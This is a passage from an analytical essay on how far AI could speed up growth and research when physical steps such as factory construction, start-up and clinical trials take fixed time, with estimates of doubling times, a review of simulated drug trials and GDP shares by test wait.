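Chip factories are a more specific worry, since they are complex and take years to build and bring up to full output. Binder told a commenter that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that producers can make up for a long wait by expanding the industry further. By the equation above, at a growth rate of 0.7, a three-year delay multiplies the capital tied up in an industry by e^2.1, or about eight. That is feasible for an industry that would otherwise need 1% of all capital,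 but not for one that would need 20%. However, producers would have to start the extra factories years before they needed the chips, so expanding the industry does little to help with the first doubling. Binder acknowledged that he had not studied chips in detail and that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in his data.

He accepts that slow adoption and regulation would delay the process, but thinks competition between countries would make it very hard to stop. This is a political argument, and the input-output tables provide no evidence for it. When Vasco Grilo shared Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, he similarly commented that the analysis shows such growth is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

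### Davidson and Hadshar's estimates

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had reached a similar doubling time a year earlier, with much simpler methods, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they describe as a rough research note. They asked how long it would take to double the number of robots and other machines with present technology if AI controlled them.

Davidson and Hadshar's preferred method compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers added value equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make production two to four times as fast, so they estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

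They also calculate how soon a robot could pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that did $240,000 of work a year would do so in five months. But a growing robot industry would have to build new factories instead of renting existing ones, and pay for them within a few years, which raises the estimate to one to two years. Savings on human labour bring it back down to about one year. But at the end of their appendix, they put the initial doubling time at "a few years", so their estimate is less precise than the agreement between the two methods suggests.

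Davidson and Hadshar treat construction time mainly as a cost. Factories now take one to two years to build, and they argue that doubling the number of robots in five months would require building factories in weeks, at great expense. This requirement is stricter than necessary, since in the table for the AK model, an economy with a one-year delay doubles in just under five months when sA is 10. But sA would have to be about 20 times the ratio they found in US manufacturing, so they are probably right that five months is not achievable with present technology.

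They expect growth to speed up as producers gain experience, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. They think the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complex things can reproduce quickly, but machines, unlike animals, would need chip factories to reproduce.

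### Commissioning, ramp-up and new designs

Davidson and Hadshar count the time to build a factory but do not separately account for commissioning or ramp-up. Binder's first post includes commissioning in the average delay for equipment, which he sets at one month in his main estimate. That seems short, given that the chemical and ore-processing plants in the RAND study took an average of seven months to start up.

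The rule of halving the construction time does not apply to commissioning, because by then the builders have installed almost everything. A factory that takes a year to build and six months to start up has an average delay of a year, not nine months. In Binder's results, lengthening the average delay from six months to a year for buildings, and from five weeks to six months for equipment, raises the doubling time from 13 months to 15. A slow start-up would therefore not change his conclusion much if production used present methods. (A plant that runs at half capacity during ramp-up also contributes something in the meantime.)

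Binder's estimate of four to eight months accounts for start-up more carefully. He adds a separate start-up delay for 19 industries, including chipmaking, metals, chemicals and electric power, and assumes AI could cut it to about a third. He counts the gradual rise of yields in chip factories among the limits AI cannot remove entirely. He also assumes regulators cause no delay.

Neither Binder nor Davidson and Hadshar include time for testing new designs. Binder says he assumes that the research needed to create AI and robot workers has already been done. His one-year estimate requires little other testing, because factories would keep using familiar methods. His four-to-eight-month estimate depends partly on equipment that nobody has built. Binder got the figures for how much cheaper and less durable each kind of equipment could become from Claude, an AI model, and says that no measurements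 support them. The RAND study also found that plants relying on untried equipment tend to run well below capacity in their first year.

Durability tests would last several doublings. Binder has also sketched a solar power system that could produce the energy to copy itself within weeks, partly because its panels would need to last only one year instead of 25. If the system doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold during the year needed to test a panel for its full life. Its builders could shorten the test with heat and strong light, or install the panels untested and replace those that failed. Installing untested panels would be risky because more than 99% of them would be less than eight months old when the first ones reached the end of their planned life. A fault that appeared after ten months would still be hidden in nearly all of them.

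## Replacing physical tests with simulation and robotic laboratories

If a computer could predict how solar panels would age, a solar company would not have to choose between running a long test and selling untested panels. Simulation has three possible uses in testing, each needing different evidence.

| Use of the simulation | Evidence it needs | Cost of a wrong prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
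| Choosing which tests to run | It picks better candidates than people do without it | Wasted tests, or good products that nobody tests |
| Making a test smaller | Its predictions correlate with real outcomes | A less precise result |
| Replacing a test | It is accurate for products that nobody has tested | A harmful or useless product reaches users |

Replacing a physical test is the only way to eliminate the whole wait, and it requires the strongest evidence. Most recent progress has been in choosing which tests to run.

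### Virtual drug trials

QuantHealth, an Israeli company, builds simulated patients from insurance claims and medical records with the names removed, according to R&D World. Its database covers 350 million people. In a simulation of this kind, software selects patients who meet a trial's entry criteria, predicts what would happen to each with and without the drug, and compares the outcomes. The software can base its predictions without the drug on the records of many similar patients. But nobody in the records has taken a new drug, so the software has to estimate its effect from its biological target and similar drugs.

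*AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026), a Reuters report from October, describes forecasts by BioinvestGPT, a Danish start-up that simulates patients using DNA data. In July the company gave Reuters its predictions for several large trials. One trial tested del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a rare muscular dystrophy. Novartis's chief executive expected peak sales of $5 billion a year, but BioinvestGPT predicted no significant benefit. The trial missed its goal in September, and Novartis lost $30 billion in market value.

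By October, five of BioinvestGPT's six predictions had been correct. This is only modest evidence of skill, because guessing by coin flip would get at least five right 11% of the time (7 of the 64 possible sequences). Always predicting disappointment, the more common outcome, is a harder baseline to beat. It would have got four of the six right, and a forecaster with that two-thirds accuracy would get at least five right 35% of the time.

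BioinvestGPT had also predicted that Biogen's drug litifilimab would fail in two trials for the most common type of lupus. Both failed, as Campbell (2026) reported in December in *Litifilimab Meets Primary End Point in CLE, Misses in SLE*. The trials had identical designs, so predicting both correctly is closer to one correct forecast than two. A Biogen executive had pointed out that few lupus drugs have ever succeeded, which makes an algorithm trained on past trials likely to predict failure anyway.

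Litifilimab succeeded in a form of lupus that affects the skin, so a company can gain a lot by choosing the right disease for its first trial. Laboratory News' *AI modelling 'could help biotechs prioritise first clinical indication'* (2026) describes a proposal to use patient data to make that choice.

A simulation can also predict the size of a drug's effect. Yesil Science's *AI accurately predicted a major heart drug trial* (2026) summarises a simulation of a trial of the cholesterol-lowering drug evolocumab. The simulation predicted a hazard ratio of 0.78 for heart attacks, strokes and similar events. *Evolocumab in Patients without a Previous Myocardial Infarction or Stroke* reports an actual ratio of 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 0.86. The researchers who ran the simulation say they finalised the model before the trial's result was public, although they posted their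 paper afterwards.

However, a 2017 trial of evolocumab in people with more advanced heart disease had already found a hazard ratio of 0.80 for a similar set of events. Copying that number would have given almost as good a forecast.

### Larger tests of AI forecasts

*CT Open*, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), tested AI forecasts on 554 trials whose results were not yet public at a set cut-off date. The researchers scored the forecasts by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of positive results and the share of negative results that a system predicts correctly. Always giving the same answer to yes-or-no questions scores 50%, as does tossing a coin.

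In the newer set of trials, the best system scored 74% at predicting whether a drug would do significantly better than the comparison treatment, and a simple neural network scored 68%. The language models were from 2025, so today's would probably do better. Results from similar human trials improved their predictions somewhat, but animal and observational studies made them worse.

Suppose a company could predict the results of whole phase 3 trials this well. About 58 of every 100 such trials succeed. If the simulator correctly predicted 74% of the successes and 74% of the failures, and the company ran only the trials predicted to succeed, it would run 54 of the 100 and 43 of them would succeed. Its success rate would rise from 58% to about 80%, but it would also abandon 15 drugs that would have worked. That could be worthwhile for a company with more candidates than it can afford to test,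 although each remaining trial would still take as long.

Testing a forecaster on old trials can make it look much better than it is. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) tested whether four language models could predict if phase 3 cancer trials would run to completion. The models could give the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials from the design alone, with the title and registry number removed. The trials were evidently in the training data, and the models often recalled the outcomes too.

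The best model had a 90% chance of ranking a completed trial above a stopped one in the main set of 675 trials. For 136 trials that the registry listed as finished only from December 2025, the chance was 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither figure measures how well AI predicts whether drugs work, since companies stop many trials for lack of patients or money.

A forecaster can also predict trial results well by knowing which kinds of trial tend to succeed, without knowing anything about the drug. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) proposes checking for this by hiding the treatment from the simulator. If the prediction hardly changes, the simulator is not really simulating the drug's effects.

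Even a perfect simulator's predictions would sometimes differ from a real trial's results, because chance affects those results. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) measured this limit in marketing, where experiments are easy to repeat. Simulated customers correctly predicted whether a change would increase or reduce clicks 70% of the time. Always predicting an increase would have been right 57% of the time, and two real runs of the same experiment would agree on whether clicks rose or fell 69% of the time. Simulation was therefore about as informative as a second experiment, but only because the experiments were so noisy.

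### Digital twins in control groups

A digital twin of a patient is a prediction of how that patient would do without the new treatment. The US company Unlearn trains models on control patients from earlier trials, then makes a prediction for each new participant before treatment starts. The organisers still assign people at random to the drug or the placebo. In the analysis, they use the predictions to remove some of the variation between patients, which makes the drug's effect easier to see. The number of participants needed becomes:

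participants with twins = participants without twins × (1 − r²)

Here r is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, after allowing for the measurements that the organisers would have adjusted for anyway. A correlation of 0.7 would halve the number of participants needed, but real correlations are usually lower. In 2025 researchers from AbbVie and Unlearn applied the method to a completed Alzheimer's trial and found correlations of 0.30 to 0.39, which would allow 9% to 15% fewer participants. If the whole reduction came from the placebo group, that group could be 17% to 26% smaller.

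The European Medicines Agency accepted Unlearn's method in 2022 for phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as a memory score. US guidance also lets companies adjust for information collected before treatment if they specify the method in advance. Regulators can accept this fairly easily because the trial stays randomised, so inaccurate twins make the result less precise but do not bias it in the drug's favour.

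Enrolling fewer participants shortens recruitment but not follow-up. If rentosertib's phase 3 trial enrolled 15% fewer patients, 272 instead of 320, it could recruit them in 22 months instead of 26. The last patient would still have to take the drug for a year.

Replacing the placebo group completely is riskier, because any error in the predicted outcomes becomes an error in the drug's measured effect. Regulators sometimes accept a comparison with past patients when a disease is rare and its course predictable. In 2017 the FDA approved Brineura for a fatal childhood brain disease after comparing 22 treated children with 42 untreated children from earlier records. Unlike simulated patients, those were real children, and the disease almost always follows the same course. *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (Nordqvist, 2026) notes that simulated outcomes cannot automatically replace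 evidence from randomised trials.

### Replacing animal tests

An organ-on-a-chip is a small plastic device with channels lined with living human cells. Fluid flows through them much as blood flows through an organ. In 2022 researchers at the US company Emulate and their partners reported testing 27 drugs on 870 liver chips. The chips detected 87% of the drugs known to damage the human liver and raised no false alarms. Some of the harmful drugs had looked safe enough in animals to enter human trials. But the study tested few drugs and was run by the company that sells the chips. In 2024 the FDA admitted the liver chip to a pilot programme under which the agency may approve new methods for particular uses.

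Other companies want to predict toxicity without testing on cells. Axiom estimates liver damage from a molecule's structure and other inputs, using models trained on data for more than 10,000 molecules, according to BiopharmaTrend.

A 2022 US law removed the explicit requirement for animal tests before human trials. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal safety studies the exception within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. That December it proposed dropping or shortening six-month monkey studies for some antibody drugs. Antibodies are a sensible place to start because animals' immune systems often react to them differently from ours.

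An organ-chip experiment takes days or weeks, so it could save months, but only where an animal study is delaying a human trial. Chips also can't yet replace studies of slow harm, because a liver chip usually works for only a few weeks and the rat study for tumours takes two years.

### A robotic laboratory

Robots can speed up physical experiments without replacing them. In 2025 Nilmani Singh, Huimin Zhao and colleagues at the University of Illinois described a laboratory that used AI and robots to alter and test an enzyme. A language model trained on protein sequences helped choose the first set of variants. Robots built the DNA, put it into bacteria, grew the bacteria and measured how well each enzyme worked. A second model, trained on the measurements, chose the next set.

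The laboratory completed four rounds in four weeks for each of two enzymes, testing fewer than 500 variants of each. One enzyme became about 26 times as active at neutral pH, which could make it more useful in animal feed. The other became about 16 times as active in the reaction the team wanted.

Most of the throughput came from testing about a hundred variants side by side. Testing 500 one after another, at a week each, would have taken almost ten years. Each round took a week, and a second set of robots would not have shortened it. Robots that work overnight and pass samples on immediately save time within a round, but bacteria still need hours to grow. Better predictions could save weeks by reducing the number of rounds.

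OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger search in February 2026. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins without living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 of them in six rounds. The best mixture cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. Three of the rounds took two months, or about three weeks each, although such reactions usually finish within a day. The system tested over 70 times as many samples as the Illinois laboratory tested for one enzyme, but each round took about three times as long. The extra time probably went into preparing materials and handling data, so it should be easier to reduce than the time bacteria need to grow.

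### When a simulation counts as evidence

The main objection to replacing physical tests is that people can trust a model only where physical results have tested it. BioinvestGPT's only wrong prediction by October was that pelacarsen would succeed. This Novartis drug lowers lipoprotein(a), a particle that carries cholesterol, but it did not prevent heart attacks or strokes. BioinvestGPT's co-founder said afterwards that "we got the mechanism wrong". No large trial had shown whether lowering lipoprotein(a) helps patients, whereas evolocumab belongs to a class of drugs that had already succeeded in large trials. Similarly, a driving simulator needs real data on how often people drive dangerously, and early predictions of battery life relied on data from batteries that researchers had already worn out.

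Supporters can reply that one set of physical results may replace many later tests. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator with 300 virtual diabetes patients in place of animal tests for software that controls insulin pumps. The simulator drew on detailed measurements of how 204 healthy people processed a meal, and on data about diabetes. Researchers could try each new version of the software on a computer before testing it in people. When the cancer drug ibrutinib went on sale in 2013, its label included simulated effects of taking it with two common medicines. The company had tested ibrutinib in people alongside another medicine that acts more strongly on the same liver enzyme, and simulated the effects of the two weaker ones.

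Laboratory analysis could also replace some trials for copies of existing drugs. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi argue that such analysis can sometimes show that a biosimilar (a near copy of a complex biological drug) matches the original so closely that another trial of its benefits adds little. They would still require a trial in people for a drug with a new target, such as an unproven mechanism in Alzheimer's disease. They want regulators to ask which uncertainty each test resolves, and to accept a model only if it has been checked against results from real patients.

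This seems right, and it means that simulation saves the most time on products that resemble earlier ones. A model can speed up approval of the tenth drug of a kind without speeding up the first. In principles published in January 2026, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency similarly call for more validation when a wrong prediction would do more harm.

A regulator would also need many correct predictions before relying on a simulator. By the same arithmetic as for self-driving cars, about 60 correct predictions in a row would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Trials report results often, so forecasters could collect 60 predictions fairly quickly for drugs in general. It would take much longer for one disease with two or three large trials a year.

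Simulators would be harder to check if companies used them to cancel trials, because nobody would find out whether the drugs in those trials worked. Companies could still run a few of the rejected trials, but Francisco Beca of QuantHealth already asks whether it is ethical to enrol patients in a trial that will probably fail, and he expects the answer to be no within about three years. If he is right, the trials that regulators most need for checking a simulator will be the hardest to justify.

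## How much of the economy waits on such steps

Faster tests and better simulators would matter most to industries that need a long physical trial before they can introduce a new product. In the United States, these industries account for about 7% of gross domestic product (GDP). Health care and construction, which depend heavily on their products, bring the share to about 19%. Spending on the tests themselves is much smaller, with drug trials at about 0.2% of GDP.

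The figures differ so much because making more of an existing product usually needs no new test. According to the FDA (2026), more than 24,000 prescription drug products are approved, and their makers can produce more of them without another trial. If every drug trial stopped tomorrow, pharmacies would still fill the same prescriptions next week, and the economy would at first lose only the work of running the trials. The loss would grow over the following decades as new drugs failed to arrive.

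The drug industry's output therefore greatly overstates how much of today's production depends on trials. But spending on tests understates how much future progress depends on them, because a cheap test can delay everything that comes after it. Keeping a steel sample under load for 11 years, for example, takes little more than a furnace and electricity.

US statistical agencies measure what industries produce and spend, but they don't sort industries by how long new products take to test. The shares below are calculated from the agencies' figures and depend on a judgement about which industries have to wait.

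### Output of the industries that wait

The calculation uses value added, which is an industry's output minus what it bought from other industries. This avoids counting the same steel once at the mill and again in a car. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) puts the total sales-based output of all industries in 2024 at $50.7 trillion, 1.7 times GDP. Manufacturing's sales-based output was 24% of GDP, but its value added is about 10%.

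The table sorts the whole economy by how long a major new product typically takes to test. The shares are for 2023 and come from BEA's *Value added by Industry as a Percentage of Gross Domestic Product* (2024). BEA warns that figures this detailed are much less reliable than its broad totals.

| Typical wait | Industries that make the product (% of GDP) | Total | Main users (% of GDP) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
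| More than five years | Farming, forestry and fishing (1.0), medicines (0.9) | 1.9% | Health care (7.4) |
| One to five years | Electricity and other utilities (1.6), vehicles, aircraft and ships (1.3), chemicals other than medicines (1.0), metals, cement and glass (0.6), chips (0.4), medical equipment (0.3) | 5.2% | Construction (4.4) |
| One month to a year | Other manufacturing (4.5), mining and oil (1.5), food, drink and tobacco (1.2) | 7.2% | |
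| Under a month, or none | Property (13.7), professional and business services (13.0), shops and wholesalers (12.4), government except hospitals (10.5), finance and insurance (7.3), information (5.3), hotels, restaurants and arts (4.4), transport (3.4), education and other services (3.9) | 73.9% | |

Producers with waits of more than a year account for 7.1% of GDP (1.9% + 5.2%). Health care and construction add another 11.8%, for a total of 18.9%.

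The evidence is best for the longest waits. A new wheat takes 12 to 16 years to develop, and medicines take an average of 12 to 13 years from first synthesis to market, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures* (2026) by EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association. Where to place vehicles, chemicals and machinery is more of a guess. But moving any one manufacturing industry to another row changes a total by at most about one percentage point, except for the mixed group of other manufacturing. The totals depend much more on how health care and construction are treated.

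Counting all of health care overstates how much of the economy waits on such steps. A hospital can shorten its queues or reorganise its wards without waiting for a new drug, and much of its work is nursing. But leaving health care out would ignore where most new medicines are used. Similarly, a builder can put up a new design in familiar concrete without a long test, but a new kind of concrete may need years of exposure to weather.

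The table covers major new products, so it exaggerates the wait for small changes. A carmaker can offer a new colour much sooner than a new engine. The table also includes waits that people impose. Without the queues and paperwork in its eleven-year schedule, a drug like rentosertib might belong in the one-to-five-year row. A new wheat variety would probably stay in its current row, because breeders would still need several harvests.

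Almost three-quarters of GDP comes from industries whose new products involve little or no waiting on physical steps. Software, media and finance, which people often picture when they imagine AI speeding up the economy, make up about 13% of GDP. A bank can offer a new kind of account as soon as its software and lawyers are ready, though it may take years to learn whether the customers repay their loans. Housing is another 9.5%, most of it the rent that homeowners are treated as paying to themselves. That output comes mainly from existing houses, so it depends little on AI or trials.

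The share of GDP from industries that produce physical goods (farming, mining, construction and manufacturing) also fell, from 18.8% in 2013 to 17.1% in 2023, according to the Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025).

### What consumers buy

US value added leaves out imports, but consumer spending includes them. This matters because American patients who take imported drugs also depend on trials. The FDA estimates that it oversees $4.1 trillion of food, tobacco and medical products, or about 21 cents of every dollar US consumers spend. That share is consistent with BEA's figure of $19.9 trillion for all consumer spending in 2024. FDA economists Walker and Nardinell have explained that agency staff calculate the FDA's figure each year, largely from BEA's spending data.

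The 21 cents cover everything the FDA oversees, and most of that money probably goes to products that need no long test. The FDA regulates about 77% of the US food supply. If that share holds for the $1.5 trillion that Americans spend on food and drink to take home, FDA-regulated groceries come to $1.1 trillion, more than a quarter of all the spending the agency oversees. A company can usually sell a new soup made from accepted ingredients without any trial in people. An archived FDA overview also gives cosmetics and dietary supplements as examples of products that companies can sell without prior approval.

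The figure also leaves out products that other agencies regulate. Consumers spend almost four cents of every dollar on cars and car parts, and another 17 on medical care. But adding the 17 cents for medical care to the FDA's 21 could count some drugs and devices twice, once as products and once as part of a hospital bill.

### Spending on development and tests

The narrower measure is what companies and governments spend to find out whether new products work. The United States spent $937 billion on research and development (R&D) in 2023, or 3.4% of GDP, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Two-thirds went to experimental development, the use of existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes.

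Development includes much work that involves no physical waiting, such as writing software. NCSES's *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company* reports development spending by industry. In 2023, the industries whose waits in the table exceed a year spent the following amounts of their own money on development.

| Industry | Development spending, 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Medicines | $71.3 billion |
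| Chips | $41.9 billion |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other transport equipment | $37.3 billion |
| Medical equipment | $17.3 billion |
| Other chemicals | $6.6 billion |
| Metals, cement, glass and utilities | $1.7 billion |
| Total | $176 billion |

That is 35% of all the development that companies paid for and carried out themselves, and 0.6% of GDP. The survey doesn't cover farms. Excluding farming, the producers with long waits make up about 6% of GDP, so their share of development is far larger than their share of GDP.

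The total leaves out work that one organisation pays another to do. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* reports three large sums paid for such R&D: $19 billion from the federal government to aerospace companies, $9 billion from foreign companies to US drug makers, and $19 billion from US companies to research firms, part of which probably went on clinical trials. Adding these raises the total to $223 billion, or 0.8% of GDP. This is an upper limit, because the three sums include research as well as development.

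Information, finance and computer services spent more on development than the slow industries did. They spent $213 billion, or 42% of what companies spent on their own development. That total includes some work with physical waits, because NCSES puts each reporting business in one main industry. For example, a software company's robots or self-driving cars could be counted under information. The slow industries' total also includes some work without such waits, since chip companies do much of their development on computers before they make any wafers.

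Only part of the $176 billion paid for tests. For medicines, EFPIA reports that 44.6% of drug companies' R&D spending in 2024 went to phase 1 to 3 trials, including 27.4% for phase 3. If the 44.6% share applied to the $114 billion of R&D that US drug makers paid for and carried out in 2023, the trials cost about $51 billion, or 0.2% of GDP.

| US spending, 2023 | Amount | Share of all R&D | Share of GDP |
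| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All experimental development | $625 billion | 67% | 2.3% |
| Companies' own development in industries with long waits | $176 billion | 19% | 0.6% |
| Phase 1 to 3 drug trials (estimate) | $51 billion | 5% | 0.2% |

Each row is part of the one above, so adding the rows together would count some R&D twice. Adding them to the industries' shares of GDP would do the same, because BEA counts R&D as investment, which is already part of GDP.

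Two other sources support the estimate for drug trials. Members of the US trade association PhRMA reported in its survey (2022) that they spent $50.4 billion on phase 1 to 3 trials in 2021, also about 0.2% of US GDP. They left 18% of their R&D spending uncategorised, so the true figure could be higher. Frontier Economics' *The economic impact of industry clinical trials across Europe* estimates that company-run trials added €35.7 billion in value in 2025, again roughly 0.2% of the region's GDP. However, EFPIA commissioned the study, and the figure includes indirect effects.

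Newer totals are unlikely to change these shares much. NCSES reported in October 2026 that business R&D grew by 6% in 2024, to $765 billion, only slightly faster than the economy. Health's share of business R&D is also similar in the United States and worldwide. Medicines and medical equipment accounted for 21% of the R&D that US companies paid for and carried out themselves in 2023. Worldwide, health companies accounted for about 20% of business R&D in 2024, according to European Commission figures that EFPIA cites.

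None of these amounts measures how long the tests take. If a company found a way to run a three-year trial for half the price, spending on tests would fall, but patients would wait just as long for the drug. If it doubled its spending to recruit at twice as many hospitals, the drug might reach patients a year sooner. A fall in the share of spending that goes to tests is therefore no evidence that the economy depends less on them.

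### When a small industry matters more than its share

Chipmaking accounts for only 0.4% of US GDP, but cars, telephones, power stations and AI all need chips. In 2021, carmakers worldwide built millions fewer cars than planned because they could not get enough chips, although the missing ones were often cheap. The 0.4% also excludes chips made in Taiwan, even though a delay at TSMC's factories there would slow many US products.

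In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how to estimate what an improvement in one industry does for the whole economy. For small improvements in a well-functioning market, the gain is:

percentage gain in GDP = (industry's sales / GDP) × percentage gain in the industry's productivity

An industry's sales are the right figure for estimating how much its productivity gains raise GDP, because better steel also makes cars cheaper. In a table of each industry's share of GDP, the same figure would count steel twice. By this rule, a 1% productivity gain throughout manufacturing raises GDP by 0.24%, although manufacturing's value added is only about 10% of GDP.

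The rule doesn't hold for large changes. An office can easily manage with 1% less electricity, but it can't make up for a power cut by buying more desks. For large changes, how much a slow industry holds back the others depends on whether buyers can do without its improvements. This is also the central question in the economist Charles Jones's model of bottlenecks.

Suppose the slow producers' goods account for 7% of spending, and everything else becomes ten times cheaper. If people keep buying goods in the same relative quantities, the slow goods' share rises to 7 / (7 + 9.3), or 43%. If people keep dividing their spending as they do now, the share stays at 7%. If they shift spending to the cheaper goods, it falls. Today's 7% is therefore a poor guide to how much slow tests would matter after a long period of rapid progress elsewhere.

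The example is too pessimistic because it assumes that the slow products get no cheaper. A drug maker can use better machinery to produce an approved drug at lower cost, and usually needs to show only that the drug hasn't changed. The full wait applies only to improvements that need a new product.

Some companies can switch to substitutes fairly easily. A company that can't get a faster aeroplane can hold more of its meetings by video, and an electricity company that doesn't want to wait for a new reactor design can buy more proven solar panels. A battery maker can improve the software that manages its batteries while it tests a new electrode. These substitutes reduce what is lost by waiting for a long test, even if they don't shorten it.

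A patient with pulmonary fibrosis has no such alternative. GDP also measures the benefit of medicines badly, because it counts what people pay for a drug and not the extra years they live. Budish and colleagues valued the survival lost to slow cancer trials at $89 billion. That estimate is very uncertain, but it was about 0.8% of US GDP in 2003, nearly as large as the whole US medicines industry's share today.

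## How far AI can speed up research that must wait for results

Estimates of how much AI will speed up research differ widely, even among people who accept that some experiments take a fixed amount of time. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects powerful AI to speed up biology about tenfold. The economist Benjamin Jones argues that the gain depends mostly on how many research tasks AI can take over. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow progress wherever developers must learn from real-world use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, thinks a much better reasoner would need far fewer experiments.

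### A century of biology in a decade

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Each copy works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and can direct experiments through robots or human assistants. He predicts that this AI would achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years of its arrival.

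Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve. Cells, animals and machines run at their own speed, and experiments often build on one another. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead. Legal rules and habits slow people down. Finally, nobody can break the laws of physics. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these limits over time, for example by developing cell tests that replace animal experiments.

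His case for a tenfold gain rests on how biology has advanced so far. He estimates that the field produces about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that together these discoveries drive more than half of its progress. A small number of researchers make most of them, often several each, which suggests that talent is scarcer than laboratory time. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria carry CRISPR, part of their immune system, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could work on many at once.

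This is a good argument about the time before someone has the right idea, but it applies less to the time afterwards. The first CRISPR treatment was approved in 2023, 11 years after researchers showed they could aim CRISPR at a chosen piece of DNA. If someone had seen its potential when it was first sighted in 1987, the 36 years from sighting to treatment might have shrunk to 11, a little over three times faster. Even that estimate is generous, because biologists in 1987 lacked the cheap DNA sequencing that later helped them work out what CRISPR does.

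Amodei does not expect 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce. He is more open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, because parallel work could greatly increase throughput. He thinks developing an effective drug might take about a year from start to finish. At that pace, researchers could complete ten trials in ten years, each depending on the last, but only one in a single year.

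He also thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that the COVID-19 vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months instead of nine. But in Pfizer's trial, the gap between doses and the safety follow-up together took 82 days, which is already more than two months.

In February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials would go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". Teslo's reply to that interview attributes a forecast of one-year trials to Amodei. In the transcript Patel supposes a year, though Amodei's essay gives a similar figure. According to the Chinese news site Sina (2026), Amodei said in September that curing most diseases within five to ten years was possible if AI could help at every stage of biomedical research.

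Amodei went further in November, saying in a video for investors before Anthropic's share sale that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*, reports that Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach called this impossible for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness. Amodei had been more cautious in his earlier essay, allowing that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

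The Alzheimer's forecast looks especially hard to meet. An eight-and-a-half-year prevention trial, the length of lecanemab's, would end in spring 2035 if it started in November 2026. That would leave about a year and a half to approve the drug and treat everyone at risk. The forecast can therefore come true only with a much shorter trial, a surrogate endpoint that regulators trust, or success for one of the antibodies already in trials.

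Anthropic's model Claude found a molecular machine that may be a new way to edit genes, according to Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*. This is an early sign of the kind of discovery Amodei has in mind. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six drug developers and the company's own programmes, including some for rare childhood muscular dystrophies. Anthropic's founders say that Claude can cut the time needed to write trial reports from months to minutes. However, analysis and preparation of the application take only four of the 133 months in rentosertib's schedule.

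Approved drugs won't show whether Amodei is right for years, because the drugs that succeed now entered development long ago. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* cites a cancer vaccine that enthusiasts credited to AI. The vaccine's first human trial started in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

### What the remaining tasks cost

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, took up Amodei's question of how much extra intelligence is worth. He treats research as a set of tasks, some for people and some for machines, and asks how much progress a laboratory can buy with a fixed budget. Leaving out constants, his formula is:

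progress = (average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

Here r is how much work the laboratory gets done on each task, and θ (theta) measures how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest. If θ were 1, this would be an ordinary average, and a huge improvement in one task could make up for neglect of another. Jones assumes θ is negative, so neglected tasks matter more. In the extreme case, where θ is minus infinity, progress depends only on the task with the least work done.

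Suppose AI becomes unlimitedly productive at a certain share of the tasks and people do the others. Jones's model then implies the following gain over research done entirely by people:

gain = (1 − share)^(−(θ − 1) / θ)

| Share of tasks AI does | Gain if θ is −1 | Gain in the strictest case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |
| 75% | 16 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 100 times | 10 times |
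| 99% | 10,000 times | 100 times |

When AI does half the tasks at no cost, the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the other half and get twice as much done on each of those tasks. In the strictest case, progress doubles. If θ is −1, the unlimited output on AI's tasks also helps, and progress quadruples instead of doubling.

The strictest case gives the same result as Amdahl's law, which allows at most a twofold speed-up when half of the work stays sequential. Jones links Amdahl's law to a θ of −1, because a computer's overall speed is a harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. The gain at a θ of −1 differs from Amdahl's limit because a laboratory can move money between tasks, while time saved on one part of a program doesn't make another part run faster. If the laboratory couldn't move money, the gain would also be twofold.

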